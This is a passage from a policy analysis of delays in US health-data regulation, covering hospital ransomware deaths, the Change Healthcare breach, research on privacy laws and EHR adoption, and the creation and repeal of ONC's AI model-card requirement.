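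The quasi-option value in this example is $2.25 million, the difference between $6 million and $3.75 million. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes it from the option value in investment theory, which measures the net gain from protecting first and is $1.25 million here.

The result depends on the hospitals being able to stop paying for encryption. If they had to spend all $6 million at the start on equipment with no other use, nothing they learned in year five would save them money, and encryption would cost more than the harm it prevented. The OECD warns that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. The state also has to revisit its rule in year five. An early rule loses much of its advantage if the agency never reviews it, and HHS took nearly 22 years to propose new encryption requirements.

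### Deaths and delayed care

Ransomware can stop a hospital from treating patients. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health counted 374 attacks on American healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021, and 44% of them disrupted care. Hospitals sent ambulances elsewhere, cancelled operations and went back to paper records.

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked the attacks to Medicare claims to find out whether they caused patient deaths. Of the 374 attacks, 74 hit a total of 163 hospitals. A hospital that turns ambulances away during an attack ends up with different patients, which would skew a simple comparison of deaths before and during the attack. The paper therefore compared patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began with patients the same hospital had discharged in the previous five weeks.

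Patients still in hospital on a given day are generally sicker than those who have gone home, so the researchers measured the same gap at two sets of comparison hospitals. One set was similar hospitals in the same state but a different hospital market, and the other was hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. The table gives the estimates from the appendix by Neprash and colleagues, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

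| Comparison hospitals | Attacks included | Rise in deaths in hospital (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals, same state | All | 1.27 | 0.41 to 2.13 |
| Similar hospitals, same state | Without the two largest | 1.15 | −0.03 to 2.33 |
| Hospitals attacked later | All | 1.40 | 0.52 to 2.28 |
| Hospitals attacked later | Without the two largest | 1.26 | 0.14 to 2.38 |

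The average death rate in these samples was about 3.7%, so the relative increase was 34% to 38%, or roughly one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients who were in the hospital when the attack began.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In a working-paper version, McGlave and colleagues used a broader set of unattacked hospitals and found a rise of only 0.77 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.07). They also found no rise in deaths within 30 days. If that measure includes patients who died in hospital, which is unclear from the working paper, some of the extra deaths may have been of people who would have died within weeks anyway. The 30-day measure may also be too noisy to show an effect this small, because more people die within 30 days than die in hospital.

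Other results in the working paper suggest that the effect is real. In the 31 attacks that news reports linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care, deaths rose more, by 1.28 to 1.87 points. Among Black patients they rose by about 2.2 points. Nearby hospitals, which took in the displaced patients, had no increase in deaths.

Ransomware very probably kills some hospital patients, but the known number is small. Paubox's *Study ties hospital ransomware to 38% mortality increase* reports that an earlier version of the research estimated 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients over six years. The true total must be higher, since the claims data cover only traditional Medicare patients.

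The money lost was modest by comparison. The number of patients fell by 17% to 25% in the first week of an attack and returned to normal within three weeks. McGlave and colleagues estimate that an average hospital lost about $1.5 million, or 0.66% of its yearly revenue, excluding the cost of investigators and lawyers. Nearby hospitals treated nearly all the displaced emergency patients, so much of that revenue went to them. Some patients were treated later or further from home. Delays are more likely to do lasting harm in emergencies such as strokes than in planned care such as knee operations.

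### The Change Healthcare attack

The February 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare permanently exposed patient data and disrupted healthcare finances nationwide. Change passes claims and payments between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which also owns a large insurer, bought it in late 2022 after the Justice Department failed to block the deal in court, according to Fierce Healthcare. The hospitals' trade body, AHA (2024), called the attack the most consequential in the history of American healthcare.

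In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive told senators that on 12 February criminals used stolen login details to enter a portal that staff used to reach their desktops remotely. The portal had no multi-factor login, so the password was enough. Nebraska's attorney general, who is suing the companies, alleges that the password belonged to a low-level customer support employee and had appeared in a chat group known for selling stolen logins, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Nebraska AG's Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare Survives Motion to Dismiss*.

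The intruders spent nine days moving through the network and copying data, and on 21 February they encrypted Change's systems. Nebraska alleges that Change had not isolated its backups, so the intruders could disable those too. UnitedHealth didn't yet know how they had got in. It cut off Change's data centres, which kept the attack from spreading but also stopped the services that providers across the country used.

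Cybersecurity Dive reported that the attack disrupted claims, payments, requests for insurers' approval of treatment and checks on patients' coverage for months. Pharmacists submitted claims by hand, and Witty acknowledged that a rural family practice had struggled to pay its staff. UnitedHealth rebuilt Change's systems from scratch. By 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again. On 1 May, Change's payment processing was still at 86% of its earlier level, and some providers reportedly couldn't file claims for eight months.

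Witty decided to pay a $22 million ransom. The group that ran the ransomware kept the money and shut down without paying the partner who had carried out the attack. That partner still had a copy of the data and took it to another gang, which asked for more money. Change made no second payment, and the data remained with criminals.

Witty said in May 2024 that his company had found no sign that the thieves had taken doctors' charts or full medical histories. The thieves did take names, Social Security numbers, insurance details and other health information. The final count was about 192.7 million people, though The HIPAA Journal notes that it may include some people twice because records spelled their names differently. Change also couldn't always tell where a person's data had come from. Of the roughly 655,000 people affected in New Hampshire, about 188,000 received letters that named no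 doctor, hospital or insurer.

Change filed its breach report on 19 July 2024, 149 days after it discovered the attack. In HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*, OCR said that the 60-day deadline for hospitals and doctors to give notice would not start running until Change or UnitedHealth had given them the information they needed. This was fair to the hospitals, which could not know whose data had been taken, but it meant patients had no firm date by which anyone had to tell them.

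To cover the missing payments, UnitedHealth had advanced providers more than $6.5 billion in interest-free loans and early payments by 26 April 2024. The loan programme eventually paid out about $9 billion, of which UnitedHealth had recovered around $3.2 billion by April 2025. Doctors complained that the company was demanding full repayment and threatening to withhold payment for new claims. The American Medical Association asked it to let practices decide when they could afford to repay, because UnitedHealth's own insurer was still rejecting claims from many of them for missing its filing deadlines.

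A loan makes up for a delayed payment, but not for one that never arrives. UnitedHealth's insurer could have restored many of the missing payments by waiving its deadlines, so those losses were recoverable even where doctors didn't recover them.

The attack also cost UnitedHealth money it won't get back. In its 2025 accounts, it set aside $799 million for loans and other customer balances it might not collect (Tiger Brokers, *UnitedHealth FY 2025 earnings from operations fell 41% to USD 19.0 billion*). It also took a $2.8 billion charge for the year, which included the last direct costs of the attack along with business exits and restructuring. In August 2026, two groups of shareholders sued the company, alleging, among other things, that it had ignored gaps in its security (Hughes, 2026, *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*).

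### What came back

In 2024, OCR closed 12 breach investigations with settlements or penalties totalling $7,813,831, according to HHS. That is about three cents for each of the roughly 243 million people affected by breaches that occurred or ended that year. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of the 12 cases concerned breaches from earlier years and OCR closed hundreds of others by making organisations fix their security. But none of the money went to victims, because HHS has yet to write its overdue rule on sharing penalties with them.

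Patients therefore depend on lawsuits. Conduent, the back-office company whose breach affected about 62 million people, has agreed to pay $80 million, according to Law360's *Conduent Inks $80M Breach Deal With 62M Class Members*. That is about $1.29 each, before any lawyers' fees. *Conduent $80M Data Breach Settlement Not Yet Approved* (Levine, 2026) reports that the judge had not approved the settlement by 22 October 2026 and had asked for more information. Yale New Haven's settlement came to about $3 a person.

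Averages are misleading for these settlements because most people claim nothing and a few can claim a good deal. *MCNA Dental Data Breach Settlement* (Levine, 2026) reports that people can receive up to $2,500 in the settlement over a 2023 breach at the dental insurer MCNA. They had to apply by 19 October 2026, more than three years after the breach, with third-party documents showing what they had lost. Someone who paid to undo a fraudulent loan may have such documents, but someone whose employer learned about an illness probably doesn't, and may also be unable to show which of several breaches was to blame.

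Credit monitoring is the more common remedy. Without filing a claim, MCNA's victims get two years of monitoring for misuse of their medical data, and Change also offered two years of credit monitoring. These services can warn people that somebody is using their identity, which makes fraud cheaper to stop. They don't undo the disclosure, and a Social Security number is still useful to a thief after two years. Change closed enrolment on 26 August 2025, apparently about two months before it sent its last notice.

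### Paying for it later

Some of the costs of late rules were software costs. For example, a hospital that bought an EHR in 2012 and needed better logins or a connection to another hospital's system in 2022 had to change a product that thousands of staff were already using.

Security added late may also harm patients. Security Magazine's *Ransomware, Data Breaches Leading to Increase in Fatal Heart Attacks at Hospitals?* describes a study in *Health Services Research* which found that more heart attack patients died in the months and years after a hospital's data breach. The study attributed the increase to hospitals' security changes after the breach, not to the hackers. Extra login steps could slow a doctor down in an emergency. If so, an earlier rule would have avoided the rush to add security after a breach, but doctors might still have had slower logins from the start.

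Data exchange raises a similar problem. By the time HHS put the ban on information blocking into effect in 2021, nearly every hospital depended on a vendor. A hospital can pay to end that dependence, but few would spend that much to avoid a connection fee. A later rule can also reduce the dependence, as ONC's requirement for standard interfaces did. OIG cannot act on fees that vendors collected before September 2023, so a clinic that overpaid in 2015 is unlikely to recover the money.

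HHS expects its proposed revision of the Security Rule to cost about $9 billion in the first year. That is nearly a quarter of the $37.9 billion that Medicare and Medicaid paid providers to adopt EHRs, and about as much as UnitedHealth lent after a single cyberattack. If most of the duties already exist, as HHS argues, much of the $9 billion would pay for work that hospitals and their contractors should have done years ago, and the total looks larger because they would have to do it all at once.

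The healthcare organisations that object to the cost and the 180-day deadline have a point about who pays. About 4% of hospitals suffered a ransomware attack from 2016 to 2021, and an attack cost the average hospital about $1.5 million in revenue. The expected loss was about $60,000 per hospital over six years, or $10,000 a year. Ransoms, repairs and lawsuits would raise this, perhaps several times over, and attacks became more frequent during the period. Even so, a hospital that counted only its own losses would have little reason to spend heavily on prevention. Patients bear most of the harm, which is a good argument both for a rule and for public money to help poorer hospitals follow it. Witty asked Congress for mandatory minimum standards, and for funding and training for hospitals that need help to meet them.

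It is harder to say whether the rule would be worth $9 billion. On present evidence, preventing deaths would not justify the cost by itself. Even if the rule prevented all 67 deaths in the higher estimate, the first-year cost would be about $134 million per death prevented, far more than the value federal agencies normally place on saving a life. The case for the rule depends more on preventing disclosures and outages. If it prevented a tenth of the disclosures that organisations reported for 2025, the first-year cost would be about $640 per person spared. Later years should cost less because organisations would have finished the one-off work. But nobody has a good figure for what a disclosure costs a patient, and a settlement of $1 or $3 a person is a poor guide because it reflects what lawyers could prove.

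### How much of this was the lag?

Some losses that happened before a rule was ready might have happened even with the rule in place. The clearest loss from lag is the data on stolen laptops and backup tapes. Reported thefts fell steeply once the breach notification rule gave hospitals a stronger reason to encrypt. If hospitals had had that reason from 2005, thieves would probably have got far fewer readable files.

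Lag is a weaker explanation for the Change Healthcare attack. Witty told senators that UnitedHealth already required multi-factor login throughout the company, and Change's experts had been recommending it to others in 2022, according to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024). A federal rule would have repeated a policy that the company was failing to carry out.

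The best argument on the other side is that a clear rule, with some chance of an audit, might have led Change to fix the portal before UnitedHealth bought the company in late 2022. Until then, no federal rule explicitly required Change to use multi-factor login. The argument depends heavily on the chance of an audit, and OCR's last round covered only 41 business associates. A login rule also would not have reduced American healthcare's reliance on one company, and that reliance is why one missing safeguard did so much damage.

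Hospital ransomware falls somewhere between the laptops and Change. Attackers usually get in through deceptive emails or known flaws in outdated software, according to McGlave and colleagues. Multi-factor login would stop some password theft, and prompt updates would close the known flaws, but criminals would still get into some hospitals. If timely, well-enforced rules had prevented a quarter of the attacks, they would have saved about 10 to 17 of the 42 to 67 patients in the earlier estimate. The quarter is a guess, and no study has measured the real share. McGlave and colleagues also recommend requiring hospitals to plan for attacks, which could save lives even when attackers succeed.

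Waiting had some benefits. Most software now has encryption built in, so requiring it would cost far less per computer than it would have in 2003. Data standards improved too. The interfaces that ONC required in 2020 use a format called FHIR, which the standards body HL7 did not publish in trial form until 2014. If HHS had fixed a format in 2010, when hospitals were about to start buying, vendors would probably have built their products around a clumsier one, and hospitals would now be paying to replace it.

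That credit applies to only part of the delay. FHIR was available in draft before Congress banned information blocking in 2016, so waiting for it can't justify the four years HHS then took to apply the ban, or the further years without a penalty. Encryption was cheap well before 2025. HHS learned very little during the time after 2005 when CMS reviewed no hospitals, because reviews were the best way to find out which safeguards hospitals were missing.

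## Would earlier rules have worked better?

Patients would probably have benefited from an earlier breach notification rule and earlier conditions on sharing records. The Security Rule is harder to judge because it was early by most measures, yet many organisations still did little of what it required. The table compares the three rules.

| | Security Rule | Breach notification | Information blocking |
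|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | August 1996 | February 2009 | December 2016 |
| Compliance date | April 2005 | September 2009 | April 2021 |
| First real enforcement | July 2008 (first payment) | January 2017 (first settlement over late notice) | February 2026 (first notices to vendors) |
| Months from statute to compliance | 104 | 7 | 52 |
| Months from compliance to enforcement | 39 | 88 | 58 |
| Months from statute to enforcement | 143 | 95 | 110 |
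| Months from final rule to first real revision | None yet after 285 (technical safeguards) | 41 | 44 |
| Hospitals with an EHR at the statute | No figure | 12% | 88% |
| Hospitals with an EHR at compliance | Below 9% | 12% | 99% |
| Hospitals with an EHR at first enforcement | 9% | 88–98% | 99% |

The Security Rule took 104 months, from August 1996 to April 2005. Breach notification took just over seven months, from 17 February to 23 September 2009. Information blocking took eight days less than 52 months, from 13 December 2016 to 5 April 2021. The adoption figures come from ONC, whose series starts at 9% in 2008. Adoption was rising, so the 2005 share must have been lower. *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (Miller and Tucker, 2008) reports a 2005 share of 41%, but on a looser measure that included systems still being installed.

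The enforcement dates depend on what counts as enforcement. OCR investigates every large breach, so hospitals faced some scrutiny over breaches long before the 2017 settlement. If only public penalties count, the wait for information blocking enforcement is 68 months so far.

Three rules are too few for statistics. In this table, the sooner a rule came into force, the longer HHS took to enforce it. The rules came into force after 7, 52 and 104 months, and HHS took another 88, 58 and 39 months, respectively, to enforce them. But three numbers have only six possible orders, and two of those are a perfect match or a perfect reversal, so chance alone would produce one or the other a third of the time. The rules also differ in subject, in how much of the work Congress did, and in who opposed them.

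The table is better evidence that a rule can be early by one measure of lag and late by another. Hospitals had to comply with the Security Rule before one in ten had a basic EHR, yet it had the longest wait from statute to enforcement, and its technical safeguards are the oldest text of the three. If HHS had met its 1998 deadline, hospitals would have had to comply by 2000. If there had still been no more reviews than CMS carried out after 2005, careful hospitals would have gained five years of clear guidance and the others probably very little.

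Breach notification was the fastest rule, and HHS replaced its weak harm test after 41 months. The rule mainly produced a public record of breaches, which HHS used to justify its 2025 security proposal and which is the source of nearly everything researchers know about the subject. Starting earlier looks clearly better here. California's law took effect in 2003, so Congress had a working model six years before the federal rule, and HHS estimated the cost at only about $17 million a year. Six more years of reports would also have covered the period before most hospitals had EHRs, which researchers now have to guess about.

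By the time the information-blocking rules arrived, hospitals depended on their vendors and vendors earned money from connection fees. ONC amended the rules within four years but postponed the changes vendors most disliked. Complaints have sped up. ONC had logged 2,450 possible claims by October 2026 (Reynolds, 2026, *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it*), up from 1,792 at the end of March, an increase of roughly 100 a month.

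### Did privacy laws slow adoption?

The best evidence against regulating early comes from states that restricted the sharing of patient data while EHRs were still spreading. By 2002 about half the states had laws that limited when hospitals could disclose patient information to outsiders without the patient's prior authorisation. In a 2009 paper in *Management Science*, the economists Miller and Tucker tested whether these laws made hospitals slower to buy EHRs. They matched an industry database of hospital software with the American Hospital Association's survey, which gave them 2,910 hospitals and adoption dates up to 2005.

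States with these laws were larger and richer than the others and had more managed care, so a simple comparison could mistake the effect of wealth for the effect of the law. That comparison showed slightly higher adoption in states with a law. Miller and Tucker therefore used instruments, meaning variables that affect whether a state has a privacy law but shouldn't otherwise affect what software its hospitals buy. One was the share of residents who had joined the national Do Not Call list, which blocks sales calls. People who dislike sales calls probably care about privacy in general, and hospitals have no reason to consider this when choosing an EHR. The other instruments were whether the state had tried to opt out of a federal scheme for identity documents, and whether it had succeeded.

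In the instrumental-variables estimates, state privacy laws reduced adoption by about 24%. If half of a state's hospitals would otherwise have bought an EHR, a law would cut that share to 38%. *State Privacy Rules Reduce Electronic Medical Sharing by 24%* (2009), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, also reports an 11% reduction for each three-year period.

Miller and Tucker argue that an EHR is worth more to a hospital if nearby hospitals have one too, because they can exchange records. In states without a privacy law, one hospital's adoption made a neighbour about 7% more likely to adopt. Miller and Tucker found no such effect in states with a law. Hospitals there also cared less about buying compatible software. The influence of neighbours whose vendors had committed to common standards was 32% weaker, and the influence of neighbours using Meditech, a large vendor with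 a closed system, was 67% weaker.

The 24% estimate is shaky. In the 2008 version it is significant only at the 10% level, and the simple comparison gives the opposite sign, so the result depends entirely on the instruments. Residents who value privacy might also object to electronic records directly, in which case some of the 24% would be due to their objections rather than the law. Miller and Tucker ran a useful check on software that monitors patients in intensive care, which has no data worth sending to another hospital. The laws had no significant effect on it, which is consistent with the paper's explanation, although that estimate was also imprecise.

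Even if the figure is right, it applies to limits on disclosure and is not evidence that requiring hospitals to encrypt laptops or review access logs would have discouraged them from buying EHRs. Slower adoption is also one of the more recoverable losses. Federal payments later raised adoption at eligible hospitals by about 8 points a year. At that rate, the payments could have closed a 12-point gap in about 18 months, though that would not have undone the harm to patients whose records were missing in the meantime.

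### The form of the law

A later study, *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016), suggests that privacy rules can help if they come with money. It examined health information exchanges using half-yearly data from 2004 to 2009, comparing local healthcare markets in states that had passed different kinds of law. According to Bhattacharya, in *Adjerid et al 2016*, the main analysis was a fixed-effects model, which tracked changes within each market over time and so removed lasting differences between markets. The results reported here come from a Carnegie Mellon press release, *Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care* (Simmons, 2016).

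| State law | Effect on working exchanges |
|---|---|
| Incentives, and a rule that patients must consent | 11% net increase |
| Incentives, no privacy rules | No measurable gain |
| Privacy rules, no incentives | Decrease |

Exchanges in the states with both incentives and consent rules also reported fewer problems with privacy concerns. A consent rule may settle an argument that would otherwise delay the project. For example, a hospital's lawyers may worry less about sending records to a rival if every patient involved has agreed.

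But the states that passed both kinds of law may have been those where interest in data exchange was growing, and a fixed-effects model doesn't control for that kind of change. The outcome measure is also crude, because an exchange counts as working whether it holds the records of most local patients or only the few who signed a form.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, since both found that privacy rules alone held back the sharing of records. Adjerid and colleagues also found that money can more than offset this effect, at least where patients have to consent. Mello and colleagues (2018), who studied the legal barriers to exchange, similarly thought that providers' worries about the law probably stemmed from economic concerns, and that cheaper exchange or bigger incentives might do more than loosening the law further.

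An early privacy rule may also give reluctant providers an excuse not to share records, an effect neither study measured. Nicolas Terry writes in The Regulatory Review that providers have cited HIPAA's Privacy Rule to keep records inside their own networks, and even to refuse patients their own records, which the rule entitles them to see. HHS finished the Privacy Rule about 18 years before the information-blocking rules. During that time, hospitals faced little penalty for withholding records, although they could be punished for sharing too much.

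### Conditions on the incentive payments

The case for earlier rules is strongest for the period starting in 2011, when the government was paying for the software. CMS asked hospitals for a single test of data exchange. It could instead have withheld a fifth of each hospital's money until the hospital had exchanged records with an unrelated provider on another vendor's system. The average hospital received $3.3 million, so a fifth would have been $660,000, enough for 33 connections at $20,000 each. Hospitals would then have had a reason to negotiate connection fees before signing a contract, while they could still choose another vendor.

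Such a condition would also have avoided the risk of locking in a data format before a good one existed. CMS could have paid for records that arrived in usable form and let vendors work out how to send them.

The record on security is less encouraging. CMS's 2010 rule did require providers to carry out or review a security risk analysis before they could claim to be meaningful users, but providers mostly certified this themselves, and OCR's later audits found that few had done it properly. Tying a rule to a payment gives organisations a strong reason to say they have complied, but their reason to actually comply comes from the chance that somebody will check.

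Many providers complained that the programme was already moving too fast. Their complaint was reasonable, since many office-based providers never joined and usability was still a problem years later. Additional conditions would have made both problems worse, particularly for small practices with no technical staff.

The complaint is mainly about the number of conditions, however, and CMS could have replaced some of them. ONC's recent cuts to its certification criteria suggest that vendors and hospitals spent some of those early years on features that weren't worth requiring. The programme seems to have brought hospital adoption forward by about five years, so even if stricter conditions had delayed it by a year, hospitals would have had EHRs about four years earlier than without the money. Those systems would also have been able to exchange records from the start. That seems worth a year's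 delay, although that relies on a rough projection and on CMS checking the results.

### Is early security spending better spent?

In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) asked whether the timing of security spending matters. They used data on 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. Spending counted as proactive if it came before a breach and reactive if it came in response to one. They compared the two with a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor raises or lowers the rate of failures such as breaches over time. The model can include organisations that had no breach by the end of the data.

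Organisations that spent proactively on security had fewer breaches, and those breaches were smaller and cheaper to notify people about. Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* concludes that hospitals that act proactively spend less on security and protect patients better. The effects were larger across whole states than within single organisations. This suggests that hospitals also benefit from their neighbours' precautions, which adds to the case for a rule.

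However, proactive spending helped less when it came from outside pressure than when the organisation chose it. The Temple University summary suggests that an organisation under a mandate may aim to comply and skip its own analysis of the threats. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) describe something similar in hospitals, some of which adopt security practices more for show than for use and so benefit from them differently.

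The timing result probably overstates the benefit of earlier spending. An organisation that invests before any breach is likely to be better run in other ways, and one that invests after a breach has already proved vulnerable. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if timing made no difference. Most of the data also predate the federal breach notification rule, so the study must have missed many breaches.

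Kwon and Johnson's result on outside pressure is limited evidence against early rules, because they compared compelled spending with voluntary spending, while a regulator usually has to choose between compelled spending and none. Careful hospitals would have bought encryption anyway. For the rest, a grudging purchase is likely to be better than none, especially for something like disk encryption, which protects the data on a stolen laptop whatever the owner's motives. Motives matter more for risk analysis, where a hospital that only wants the paperwork can produce a document that nobody uses.

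### What makes rules slow

GAO reviewed 16 federal rules in 2009 and found they had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The sample is small, but it suggests HHS is not unusual. The information-blocking rules took 41 months from statute to final rule, a little under GAO's average, and the Security Rule's 78 months were well within the range. The required reviews and waiting periods account for less than a year of that time.

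Comments are the usual suspect, and a poor one, since OIG took three years over its information-blocking penalties with only 49 of them.

Changes of administration explain more. In December 2020, weeks before President Trump's first term ended, HHS proposed changes to the Privacy Rule to help providers coordinate care and give patients faster access to their records. *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026) reports that the proposal lay dormant through President Biden's term. HHS revived it in Trump's second term and announced the final rule in November 2026. *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) puts the time from proposal to final rule at 5 years, 11 months and 6 days, or 71 months. Without the four years of Biden's term, it would have been 23 months.

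That delay hurt patients. The new rule halves the time a provider has to hand over a patient's records, from 30 days to 15 (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Providers have 240 days from publication to comply, until July 2027. The rule also sets terms for sending records to patients' apps (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). It adds a formal definition of an electronic health record to the Privacy Rule, about eight years after 98% of hospitals had one.

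The pending revision of the Security Rule could go the same way. HHS published the proposal 14 days before a change of president, so the new administration inherited a costly and unpopular draft. By contrast, HHS proposed its main package of HITECH changes in July 2010 and finished it in January 2013. That was late by the statute's standards, but it took only 30 months, all under one president. An agency that wants a rule to survive would be wise to propose it early in a term.

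Troutman Pepper Locke also suggests that delays are more likely without a binding deadline. The three rules only partly support this. HHS missed its deadlines by years for the Security Rule and for sharing HIPAA penalties with victims, and faced no consequences. It almost met the deadline for breach notification, where Congress had left it little to draft and had set a default that would apply if it was late. A deadline seems to work when the agency has little to do and faces consequences for missing it.

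A lapse in funding can also weaken a compliance deadline. During the government shutdown in late 2025, ONC's website and testing tools were offline and its staff couldn't help vendors. The rule still required vendors to update their certified products by 1 January 2026, but ONC announced in its *Enforcement Discretion Notices* that it would not act against those who missed the date for certain criteria.

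The prospect of a lawsuit slows rulemaking because agencies take longer to justify their decisions. A lawsuit can also undo a rule that was finished quickly. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), HHS amended the Privacy Rule to restrict disclosures of patients' records for investigations of lawful reproductive care. It finished the amendment in 2024, about a year after proposing it, a pace that Troutman Pepper Locke calls an outlier driven by politics. In June 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down most of the amendment.

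Haste was probably not the main reason the reproductive health rule failed. The court held that HHS had exceeded its authority, which three more years of drafting would not have expanded. HHS wrote the breach notification rule in half the time, and that rule has lasted because it closely followed its statute. The reproductive health rule relied on the general wording of a 1996 law, which gave a court far more room to disagree.

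## How long have AI rules taken so far?

The model card requirement is the AI rule most like the three health rules, because ONC wrote it for the same certified EHRs. ONC finalized it eight months after proposing it, compared with 54 months for the Security Rule. ONC has since repealed it, about two years after vendors had to start complying. General AI rules vary more in timing. California went from bill to binding law within a year, while the European Union postponed the main duties of its AI Act before they took effect.

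### What an AI model card contained

Many EHRs come with predictive tools, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From 31 December 2024, vendors of certified EHRs had to show users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied. They also had to analyse and manage each tool's risks. HHS (2023) called the transparency rules the first of their kind.

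| Group | Attributes | What the vendor had to state |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who built the tool, who paid for it, and what it predicts |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and its role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limits |
| Development | 4 | Which patients' data trained it, and whether it uses race or similar variables |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer looked for bias and reduced it |
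| Outside validation | 4 | Who tested it on other data, where and how |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness results, and any studies of patient outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | How anyone monitors it after installation, including on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates and corrects it |

For some attributes, including outside validation, a vendor could comply by stating that it had no information. Even that could help a hospital, since a lack of validation information suggests that no independent party has tested the tool. But vendors had to provide the full card only for tools they supplied with the EHR. If a hospital bought a tool elsewhere or built its own, the EHR only had to include a place to record the same facts.

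One well-known failure suggests how much a card could have helped. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that chose patients for extra care by using their past costs to estimate their medical needs. Because Black patients often get less care, it rated them as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A card would have had to state that the tool predicted cost, and a careful reader might have seen the problem.

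The other failure, in a sepsis tool from the EHR vendor Epic, would have been harder to spot. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the tool on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis and still raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Its accuracy score was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. A card would have listed Epic's own figures, which the hospital could have tested, but only local testing would have shown that they were wrong.

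| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2023 | ONC publishes the proposal | |
| 13 December 2023 | ONC releases the final rule | 8 |
| 31 December 2024 | Vendors must supply the cards | 20 |
| 29 December 2025 | ONC proposes to remove them | 32 |
| 28 October 2026 | ONC publishes the rule removing them | 42 |
| 28 December 2026 | The removal takes effect | 44 |

The requirement became binding a little over five years after Obermeyer and colleagues published their paper. No statute had ordered it, so ONC had no deadline. The agency used its existing power to set certification criteria, which made the rule quick to write but also left a later administration free to remove it without going to Congress.

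According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that start on 1 January 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a physician's commentary on the rule, gives 28 December as the date the model card requirement ends. Vendors still have to provide the cards until then.

### Why ONC removed the cards

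President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and ONC cited the order when it finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told agencies to review what they had done under it. ONC relied partly on this instruction in its proposed rule of December 2025, although it acknowledged that it had proposed the cards six months before Biden's order.

ONC also gave reasons of its own:

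- EHR vendors had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the cards.
- It knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or changed one.
- The benefits it had predicted were not appearing. In 2023 it had estimated that better choices of sepsis tools alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years.
- The rule bound EHR vendors but not the many other companies selling health AI, and ONC had no power to bind those companies.
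- Vendors thought the duties discouraged innovation.

In the final rule, ONC repeated that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that compliance discouraged investment. It added that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

The complaint about unequal treatment is the strongest of these. A rule that applies to EHR vendors rather than to the tool itself puts them at a disadvantage against companies that sell the same kind of software separately. But that disadvantage could equally justify extending the duty to those companies. ONC lacks the power to do that, which is a reason to ask Congress for it.

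The argument that the benefits have not appeared is much weaker, because ONC judged a ten-year forecast after less than one year. The EHR Association wrote its letter about clinicians' lack of time in April 2025, when the cards had been compulsory for under four months. Its members were the companies that had to pay for the cards.

Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the whole October rule will save vendors $108.1 million a year. The $1.55 billion in the title is the present value of that saving continued forever at a 7% discount rate ($108.1 million / 0.07 ≈ $1.544 billion). That total covers all 14 deleted certification criteria and the other revisions as well as the cards, so it gives little idea of what the cards alone cost.

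### Did anyone use them?

We can't conclude much about whether people used the cards from the lack of published evidence, especially after a single year. ONC had no usage data, and the rule did not require anyone to collect any. Vendors could probably have counted how often users opened the screens, and ONC could have asked for those counts before deciding.

ONC is probably right that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside. A nurse responding to an alert at night has no time to study the choice of training data. Several commenters replied that this didn't matter, because the cards were for the people who buy and approve tools. A hospital's AI committee might read a card only once, before installing the tool, but that reading could matter more than hundreds at the bedside.

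The California Department of Justice (2026) offered some evidence of demand for the cards in its comments on the proposal. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began asking hospitals about their algorithms in August 2022. Many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that a tool was unbiased and said that vendors kept important details secret. Some had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether that reduced bias. The cards were meant to fill such gaps in information, but the inquiry began more than two years before they were compulsory, so it can't show how well they did.

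Bonta also cited the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 respondents to its survey rated transparency as important, but they could say so without acting on it. The coalition's voluntary model card is better evidence because 36 health systems had used it. Still, 36 is a small number, and these were probably among the systems most interested in AI.

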